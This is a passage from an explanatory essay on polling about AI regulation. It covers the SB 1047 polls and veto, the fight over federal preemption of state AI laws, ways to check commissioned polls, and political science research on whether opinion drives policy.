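Wiener called Bold Decision's question the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen. Strictly speaking, the poll was not a push poll, which is a fake survey that a campaign uses to spread a message to thousands of voters, because Bold Decision collected and reported answers. Even after hearing only the opponents' case, just 46% of respondents opposed SB 1047. That result is a poor estimate of what Californians thought of the bill but a fair one of how they might respond if they heard only that side.

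In September AIPI tried to settle the argument by having its director write a poll's questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. This time the 1,018 likely voters surveyed read the opponents' arguments first. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill.

| Poll (2024) | Sponsor's position | What voters read | Support | Oppose |
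|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | For the bill | The dangers it addressed | 77% | not in summary |
| AIPI, July | For the bill | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | Against the bill | Its costs only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | For the bill, wording agreed with a critic | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The account of this collaboration comes from the bill's supporters. AIPI's release doesn't quote Ball, and the blog Astral Codex Ten, which also describes the poll, relied on anonymous sources who had backed the bill. But AIPI named Ball and printed his biography, so he could easily have objected if he hadn't taken part. Agreeing to the wording doesn't mean he endorsed the headline.

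Ball was one critic, and the September question included the kind of objections he cared about, such as the risk that the bill would concentrate power and harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download). It left out the Chamber's warning about jobs and companies leaving, though AIPI's July question had included a version of it. Support was near 60% with either set of objections, which is good evidence that most Californians would have favoured the bill after a short, fair description.

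The same survey also contained results less favorable to the bill. When AIPI listed prominent supporters and opponents, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, so the ratio of support to opposition fell from 2.5 to about 1.5. The listed supporters included Elon Musk and two celebrated AI researchers, and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. In a real campaign, voters would have heard those names more often than a neutral summary of the bill.

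Few people seem to have known much about SB 1047 before a pollster described it. Ball recalled on the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that much of the debate happened on Twitter and Substack and that conventional media came to it late. When most respondents first learn of a bill from the poll question, whoever writes the question has unusual influence over the answer.

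This makes the most detailed findings the least believable. In early August AIPI asked about amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed, and reported that 69% wanted whistleblower protections to cover contractors as well as employees. Hardly any respondents can have considered that question before. Legislators still amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's concerns, which AIPI had published the poll to prevent.

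### The governor's veto

SB 1047 passed the California Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Some lawmakers had polls in mind that summer. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had four AI bills of her own, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, "This is polling at astronomical rates." She meant protection from AI in general, not SB 1047, and she had already decided to legislate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In AIPI's July survey, 52% of respondents had wanted him to sign it and 14% had wanted a veto. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions no polls, though Fortune (2024) mentioned a YouGov poll in its report on the veto. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California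 shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Newsom's supporters and donors had given him other reasons to veto the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist who was a friend of his. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto, followed by Pelosi. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to him that the bill would stifle innovation and duplicate federal work. Astral Codex Ten's sources also pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Lovely calculated that three of the eight members of Congress had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software firms, counting donations from employees. But those three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they could have opposed the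 bill to protect local jobs even without the donations.

Later events suggest that the size of the models wasn't Newsom's main objection. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the governor convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 applies to the largest developers, but it mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Anthropic had endorsed it. Polls had shown majority support for regulation throughout, so they don't explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. SB 53's lighter requirements and the weaker industry opposition to it are a better explanation.

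Newsom also had little to fear from voters. In a July AIPI poll, 47% of respondents, the largest group, said a legislator's support for SB 1047 wouldn't affect their vote.

### The fight over state laws

The second dispute is about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate softened the ban so that states could regulate AI but would lose access to some federal money if they did. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues put that amount at $500 million in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

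Both sides published polls before the Senate voted. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the ten-year ban. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found 55% opposed and 18% in support in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). The technology trade group TechNet (2025) found that 76% of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development, while 24% wanted states to set their own.

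TechNet's two figures add up to 100%, so it seems to have counted nobody as unsure or as wanting both levels of government to act. When Common Sense Media's pollster offered "both" as an answer, 73% of voters chose it. In TechNet's survey, voters with that view would have had to pick one level.

The two sides had also asked about different things. A national policy replaces state rules with federal ones, whereas the moratorium would have discouraged or blocked state rules without replacing them. A voter could sensibly want the first and oppose the second, and many probably do. In November 2025, when Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, the Institute for Family Studies (2025) found 57% opposed, and TechNet (2025) again found 75% in favour of a single national policy. If both polls describe the same electorate, at least 32% of voters held both views.

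In an article about whether to pause state laws, Moore (2025), TechNet's president, nevertheless used the 76% to tell Congress that the public wanted it to lead. That figure would be fair support for passing a national law, but it is little evidence of whether the public would support pausing state laws without one.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The margin was far more lopsided than in any of the polls. It exaggerates how united senators were, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, argued that Congress shouldn't block state protections before passing its own for children and privacy.

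State officials had given senators a strong reason to resist the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, as had seventeen Republican governors. These officials would have lost power under the moratorium, whatever the public thought. A Republican senator can more easily ignore a think tank's poll than the governor of her own state. The polls may have reassured senators that opposing the moratorium was safe, but the vote is easy to explain without them. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, launched only in August, so its campaign money couldn't have been a threat in July.

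After the attempt to use the defence bill failed, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House also put pressure on individual states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to its majority leader. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so championing the bill evidently hadn't turned Republican voters against him.

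Congress returned to the subject in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That month, the Tech Oversight Project polled Trahan's district to show that her voters disagreed with her. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

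On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This is close to what the poll's sponsor wanted, but the timing fits the election much better than the poll. Democrats had won both houses of Congress two weeks earlier, and she no longer needed the same compromise with Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

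Congress still had not passed a preemption law when Fiefia debated the industry's case in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him objecting that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The head of a technology trade group replied that companies needed one consistent standard and warned that, without it, small firms might withdraw from some states.

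### Do such polls manufacture support?

Critics say that sponsors use polls like these to create the opinion they claim to find. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, makes this case in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) against a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. ITIF complained that respondents had to choose between helping workers and letting companies profit while eliminating jobs, as if no policy could do both. Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%).

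Blue Rose also showed people an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then measured how far it moved them towards the Democrats. Like the informed ballot question in Tony Fabrizio's memo, this tests a message rather than measuring what voters already thought. ITIF's criticism of the headline is weaker, because dismissing the question about superintelligence as science fiction and preferring the one about optimism is also an editorial choice.

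Some political science research supports the critics. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro used interviews and White House documents to study the fight over President Clinton's health reform of 1993 and 1994. Clinton and his advisers settled the main features of the plan to suit their own aims, then used polls and focus groups to find wording that would win public support for it. Jacobs and Shapiro called this "crafted talk". They argued that politicians use polls more to craft messages than to choose policy, because a successful message lets them pursue the policies they want without losing votes at the next election.

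On this account, an AI poll would mostly affect speeches. Senators who oppose preemption would learn to talk about children's safety and those who favour it would learn to say "patchwork", but they wouldn't change their votes. An advocacy group with a panel survey probably can't manufacture lasting public support either, since Clinton couldn't do it with professional pollsters. Support for his health plan fell as opponents attacked it with crafted messages of their own, and the plan failed. Jacobs and Shapiro also thought politicians follow opinion more closely as elections approach, so their finding doesn't rule out that polls influence policy.

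Sponsors accused of manufacturing opinion can respond well by publishing their questionnaires, so that anyone can judge the wording, and by pointing to independent pollsters who get similar results. AIPI published full results in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and tested whether voters' preferences stayed the same when the wording changed.

Publishing a poll's questions exposes problems only to people who read them. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) includes the wording of a liability question that offered the option of protecting AI companies even if their systems helped someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Only 20% chose that option, while 59% chose letting people sue. The loaded wording may have mattered less than it appears to, since the same respondents favoured more oversight over faster progress by 54% to 23% in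 a question that didn't mention weapons.

Other pollsters' results also support the sponsors' broad finding that the public wants some regulation. In a Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 80% wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed, well above the 54% reported by the advocacy group Demand Progress. Gallup had a partner with its own interest in AI policy, but Quinnipiac, which had no such partner, found 86% support for safety standards a year later.

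But agreement on the broad question doesn't show that sponsors are right about narrower ones. Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, they called their questionnaire "definitively unbiased", partly because some respondents complained that it favoured AI. Such complaints are weak evidence, since people who hate AI may think even a neutral question favours it.

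Toscano and Stone concluded that Americans are sceptical of "accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. They showed voters unattributed quotations from well-known people. Voters agreed, by 35% to 21%, with a statement by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win. They split evenly, 32% to 31%, on a claim by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV, who asked AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment. These figures hardly show that the public rejects fast development, though someone who read only the conclusion would think they did.

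### Checking a commissioned poll

A reader with ten minutes and the full questionnaire can catch most of these problems.

1. Find out who paid. Rosenblatt's memo doesn't name the Chamber of Commerce, and readers learned of its role from journalists. Knowing the sponsor tells the reader which way any slant is likely to run.

2. Read everything respondents read, including earlier questions. The Chamber got its result into a Politico newsletter before it published the full results. Until the wording is public, a poll on an unfamiliar bill deserves very little weight.

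3. Compare the question with the bill. Check whom the law would cover, what it would make them do, and whether the poll is about the decision that lawmakers actually face.

4. Look for the answer that the sponsor's opponents would want to give, and for "both" and "not sure". AIPI left out "not sure" when it asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, and 60% called the bill "just right". When it asked how legislators should vote and did offer that option, 38% took it.

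5. Match each claim in the summary to a question. Rosenblatt wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. None of the five questions in his memo asked about that. The concern appears only in the text that voters read before answering.

6. Watch for statements with a reason built in. TechNet (2025) asked whether people agreed that a national standard was important *so that* American companies could get some benefit from it. Someone who likes the benefit may agree without having a view on the standard.

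7. Find the least flattering result in the full tables and ask whether the sponsor's conclusion survives it.

8. Look for a poll by someone with the opposite interest, or by people who would catch each other's bias. Fox News (2026) has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its surveys together. Rival polls can be informative even when both are slanted. Bold Decision found that Californians preferred federal to state policy on AI by 51% to 25%, while AIPI and Ball found that 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing and 34% wanted to leave it to the federal government anyway. The most likely reading is that many Californians would rather have a national law but don't want to wait for one.

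## Whether opinion moves leaders or leaders move opinion

California enacted an AI safety law in 2025, when most Californians wanted AI regulated. This doesn't show that public opinion produced the law, because most Californians had also supported the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier. Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes in the direction of public opinion. Calling a law responsive is a causal claim that legislators would probably have acted differently if the public had wanted something else. In opinion leadership, politicians, experts or other prominent people change what the public wants.

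Suppose 70% of a country wants AI systems tested before release, and the legislature then requires testing. The poll and the law fit four explanations. Legislators may have followed the public. A popular president may have campaigned for testing and persuaded both voters and legislators. An accident may have alarmed both groups. Or legislators may have had their own reasons and agreed with the public by chance. Chance agreement isn't rare, since two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins agree half the time.

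### Evidence that policy follows opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compares changes in US public opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979, which is a better test than comparing a single poll with a single law. When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. They matched most often after large, lasting shifts in opinion on salient issues. Opinion also seemed to affect policy more than the reverse.

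Page and Shapiro called opinion a "proximate cause" of policy, meaning the last cause in a chain. Holmberg (1997), in *Dynamic Opinion Representation*, points out that they didn't examine how far political elites had already shaped that opinion. If a president wins over the public in January and Congress follows the public in June, Page and Shapiro's method counts it as policy following opinion. They also warned against concluding that democratic responsiveness pervades American politics.

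In a 2003 review of the published research, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of tests and a substantial effect in at least a third. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained strong when researchers accounted for parties and interest groups. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues with voters in October 2026, so these findings are only moderately encouraging for people who poll on it.

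Burstein also doubted that the findings applied to policy in general. Most studies start from survey questions, and pollsters tend to ask about issues that are already prominent, where officials have the most reason to listen to the public. *Democracy's Denominator* starts from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and finds little or no relationship between opinion and policy. Both results can be right if officials follow the public on a few well-known issues and do as they like on the rest. The number of polls on AI isn't good evidence that AI is one of those few issues, because campaign groups paid for many of the polls.

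### Whose opinion counts

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page argued that policy follows the preferences of affluent people and organised interests. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which side the main interest groups took. The coefficients below measure how strongly each group's preferences predicted the outcome.

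| Whose preferences | Examined alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Once the model included the other two groups, average citizens seemed to have almost no influence. But Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, describes a system in which ordinary people still often get the policies they want because richer people want the same ones. In his reply, *Reconsidering the Middle*, the political scientist Peter Enns agreed that both groups fairly often get what they favour, but disputed how much of this was coincidence and what followed from it.

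Middle-income and affluent people often support the same policies, which makes their influence very hard to separate. Their support had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which average citizens had a little over half the influence of the affluent, then estimated average citizens' influence with a method similar to Gilens and Page's. The estimate was close to zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens disputes the simulation.

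Bashir also found that the middle-income side got its way on 47% of the 185 proposals on which the two income groups took opposite sides. This near-even split is weak evidence of equal power, because middle-income people more often preferred to leave things as they were. Most proposals fail anyway, so they could often get their way without influencing policymakers.

The newest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals where the income groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this selection can hide an influence that exists. Some invented figures illustrate the problem:

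| Proposals | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like them more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent like them more | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Affluent like them less | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Affluent like them less | 70% | 50% | 30% |

If each row has the same number of proposals, those with 30%, 50% and 70% low-income support all pass 30% of the time on average, so low-income support seems to make no difference. But the chance of passing rises with low-income support both among the proposals that the affluent like more and among those they like less. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data.

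The invented figures don't show that officials listen to low-income people, because two opposite accounts fit them exactly. In one, officials ignore low-income people, and a proposal's chance of passing is 5 percentage points plus half of affluent people's support. In the other, officials weigh both groups equally, and the chance is a quarter of the sum of the two groups' support, plus 10 points for any proposal that affluent people support more than low-income people do, perhaps because industry lobbies for such proposals. Enns therefore concludes that Gilens's data can't show which income group has more influence.

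When Enns treated the public as a single group, policy tracked its preferences about as closely as it tracked those of interest groups, even when the model included both. He also points out that families at the 90th income percentile are far from the very rich. In 2022 such a family earned about $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the article with Enns in a May 2026 blog post. Gelman accepted the point about method but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, because it still seemed to him that "rich people rule". The survey data include too few rich people to test that.

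Interest groups may matter more than income groups for AI policy. Gilens and Page found that organised business interests predict policy, and Enns found the same. These interests include AI companies and their investors, so even a popular AI law can fail if they oppose it. Based on Enns's figures, public support should still improve its chances.

### The public as a thermostat

Even in a perfectly responsive country, polls and policy can move in opposite directions. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, explained how with a simple formula:

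R = P* − P

People's demand for more of a policy (R) depends on the gap between the amount they prefer (P*) and the amount they have (P). If the government supplies more, P rises and R falls, just as people in a cold room stop asking for heat once it is warm. Wlezien found that Americans' demand for more defence spending fell after budgets rose, and that demand responded similarly across a set of social programmes.

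Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100, and five voters prefer levels of 20, 40, 60, 70 and 90. The current rules are at 30, so four of the five (80%) want stricter ones. Average demand for stricter rules is the average preferred level minus the current level, or 56 − 30 = 26. Then a new law raises strictness to 65. Now two of the five (40%) want stricter rules, and average demand is 56 − 65 = −9. An industry group could truthfully report that the share of voters who want stricter AI rules had halved, even though no voter had changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

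The effect depends on what the survey asks. In the Annenberg survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and that share should fall after a major law passes. Quinnipiac asked about a fixed policy, independent safety standards, and found 86% support, which need not fall. A legislator who wants to know whether voters regret a law should look at questions about a fixed policy.

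Similarly, people want AI development to slow down when its actual pace exceeds the pace they prefer. In March 2023, 33% of Americans wanted AI to slow down, and in October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast. AI advanced quickly between those dates, so many people could have come to see its development as too fast without changing the pace they prefer.

The thermostatic model requires the public to notice changes in policy. Wlezien expected the effect where policy is clear and people care about it, but few Americans probably know what California's law requires. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the model fits partisan issues but that other kinds need different models. On issues of cultural change, opinion can move in the same direction for decades as society's values shift. AI doesn't yet divide the parties as taxes do, so the thermostatic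 model may not fit it. Pollsters could test this by asking the "too little" question in states that pass AI laws and in similar states that don't.

### How leaders shape opinion

John Zaller, whose account of half-formed opinions helps explain unstable survey answers, argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* that most political ideas reach people from elites through the news. People who follow the news closely receive more of these messages, and they accept them unless they notice a conflict with their own values or party. Elite cues, which are public signals from leaders or experts that people use to form their own opinions, help people notice such conflicts.

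Zaller's theory predicts that the people who follow politics most closely will support a consensus most when leaders agree, and will split along party lines when leaders split. Early in the Vietnam War, better-informed Americans supported the war more than others did, whether they were liberal or conservative. After liberal leaders turned against it, well-informed liberals did too.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) draws on repeated interviews with the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions, which fund state pensions, in the stock market. During the campaign, people's views on the plan became more closely tied to their choice of candidate. Lenz found that this was mostly because people learned where their candidate stood and adopted his position, rather than because they chose a candidate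 based on the plan. He also found that voters judge leaders on performance, such as the state of the economy. If that holds for AI, a president could lose votes after an AI disaster even among people who have no view on AI laws.

Only some of those who speak in public can lead opinion in this way. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared the content of television news with changes in Americans' policy preferences between surveys. Opinion tended to move towards the positions of news commentators, experts and popular presidents, but not those of unpopular presidents. It tended to move away from the positions of special interest groups. The head of an AI company who warns about AI is both an expert and an interested party. Some people will find the warning more credible because it seems to go against the company's interests, while others will suspect advertising,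 or an attempt to burden smaller rivals with rules.

In 2026, cues from political leaders also crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, both called for federal action on AI, while Trump backed fast development, according to The Straits Times. A Republican who followed the news closely would have heard both positions from her own side. On Zaller's account, the party gap should therefore be smaller than on an issue where all Republican leaders agree. The October 2026 party gap over the pace of AI fits his theory if Trump influenced his supporters, but a gap already existed in December 2025, so Trump's 2026 statements can't be the whole cause.

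### The timing in 2023 and 2026

A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates of polls can rule out some explanations. The table compares four poll series with the timing of the CAIS statement of 30 May 2023 and the events of July to September 2026.

| What people said | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry little or not at all about AI (Rethink Priorities) | 71%, April 2023 | 68%, 2–3 June 2023 | CAIS statement |
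| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | GPT-4, the open letter on a pause, CAIS statement |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | A researcher's resignation, AI companies' calls for a slowdown |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | OpenAI's hacking incident, the resignation, the calls |

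Public fear of AI predated the CAIS statement. Two weeks before its release, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could put humankind's future at risk. Rethink Priorities' two surveys come closest to isolating the statement's effect. The share of people who worried little fell 3 points between the surveys, but this could be chance. If each survey were a random sample of about 2,400 people, the margin of error on the difference would be ±2.6 points, and the weighting probably makes the true margin wider. The second survey also took place only three or four days after the statement, before many people would have heard of it.

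Pew recorded a much larger change, but its surveys were eight months apart. In that time ChatGPT became a household name, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known researchers began warning publicly about AI. Any of these could have raised concern. Local officials grew more worried over the same period, probably in response to the same news.

No pollster asked about the CAIS statement before its release, so agreement before and after can't be compared. YouGov's July 2023 poll found higher agreement than its June poll, but the two were too different to show a trend, so the higher figure can't be credited to the statement's growing fame.

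In 2026 the warnings were stronger and better known. The Straits Times reports that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Most Americans had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, but the share who saw AI as harmful to society rose by only 3 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise, so a dramatic shift is unlikely but a modest effect is possible.

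The September poll can't show whether the companies changed people's minds about slowing down, because Reuters/Ipsos reported no earlier figure for comparison. Comparing people who had followed the news with people who hadn't wouldn't show this either, because people who were already worried may have followed the news more closely.

The timing also gives little support to the idea that rising public worry drove the companies to speak out. Pew's figure was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026, and a steady level of concern can't by itself explain why companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026 rather than a year earlier. The hacking incident and rapid progress in AI explain the timing better, although years of public concern may have led the companies to expect a good reception.

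Pollsters could learn more by having a survey under way when news breaks. Suppose a survey of 2,000 people runs for ten days, and a large AI company announces a pause on the fifth day. If each person were randomly assigned a day to receive the questions, those who answered before and after the announcement should differ only because of what happened in between. The comparison would still mix the effect of the announcement with that of any other news that week, but it would be far better than comparing two surveys taken months apart.

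### Experiments with arguments and cues

Experiments avoid the problem of timing by randomly assigning people to hear different messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A few headlines about catastrophe were evidently enough to make people more concerned about it, at least for the length of a survey. The headlines didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

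In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) measured how much a policy's content affects public support for it. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, left control to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones (roughly 56% to 44%). The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

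In the experiment, left-right ideology made no significant difference to respondents' support for regulation or to the kinds of regulation they preferred. Zaller would expect roughly this on an issue where party leaders hadn't yet given clear and opposing cues. But respondents first read a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits, and no party or politician endorsed the proposals, so the experiment can't show how they would react to an endorsement.

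Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, fits public preferences less well than the European Union's does. Americans preferred safety and government authority. This is some evidence that AI policy in the United States does not follow public opinion. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also put less weight on safety than others did. If American policy leans towards innovation partly because such people have more influence, that would fit Gilens and Page's account, but lobbying by companies would also explain it.

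The best hint about how cues from prominent people affect opinion comes from the California survey that the AI Policy Institute wrote with Dean Ball. Support for SB 1047 fell from 62% to 48% once a question named prominent people on each side. The same respondents answered both questions, and the wording changed in other ways, so the names may not account for all of the 14 points. A cleaner experiment would describe one AI bill to everyone and tell random groups that Trump, Sanders, an AI company or nobody supports it. If the endorsements moved opinion more than the arguments did, polls that leave out endorsements would predict support poorly once a campaign began.

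### When polls change opinion

A published poll can also influence opinion by showing readers what other people think. Political scientists call a shift towards the majority view a bandwagon effect. David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra tested for it in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014). For each of three policies, they told participants what share of the public supported it, choosing the figure at random between 20% and 80%. People who read a higher figure were more likely to support the policy themselves. This seems to be partly because people treat a majority as evidence that a policy is sensible, which is reasonable when they know little about it.

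Many people know little about AI policy, so a bandwagon effect on their opinions is plausible. Any one poll probably has a small effect, because most people never see it. Suppose one person in five reads about a poll, and every 10 points of reported support raises readers' support by 1 point. A sponsor who inflated the result by 15 points would then raise public support by only 0.3 points. Steady coverage over several years might have a larger effect.

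Polls can also correct false beliefs about what other people think. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported several major climate policies, while the average estimate of that support was between 37% and 43%. People who think they are in a minority may keep quiet, so an accurate poll could encourage them to speak up. CAIS similarly said its statement would create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously.

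An accurate poll on AI could have the opposite effect. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how many others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, but the actual figure was 9%. A typical reader who saw the actual figure would learn that fewer people share this fear than she had thought. A campaigner would do better to publicise the 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement a few weeks later.

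No published experiment seems to have tested the bandwagon effect with an AI poll. Researchers could run one without deceiving participants, because polls on the CAIS statement have produced such different results. They could tell one random group that 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement, tell a second that 70% of American voters did, tell a third nothing, and then ask everyone for their own view. Since participants may respond differently to students' opinions than to voters', two more groups should each see a different result for the general public, such as YouGov's 55% and Rethink Priorities' 59%. Detecting an effect from such a small gap would require a very large sample.
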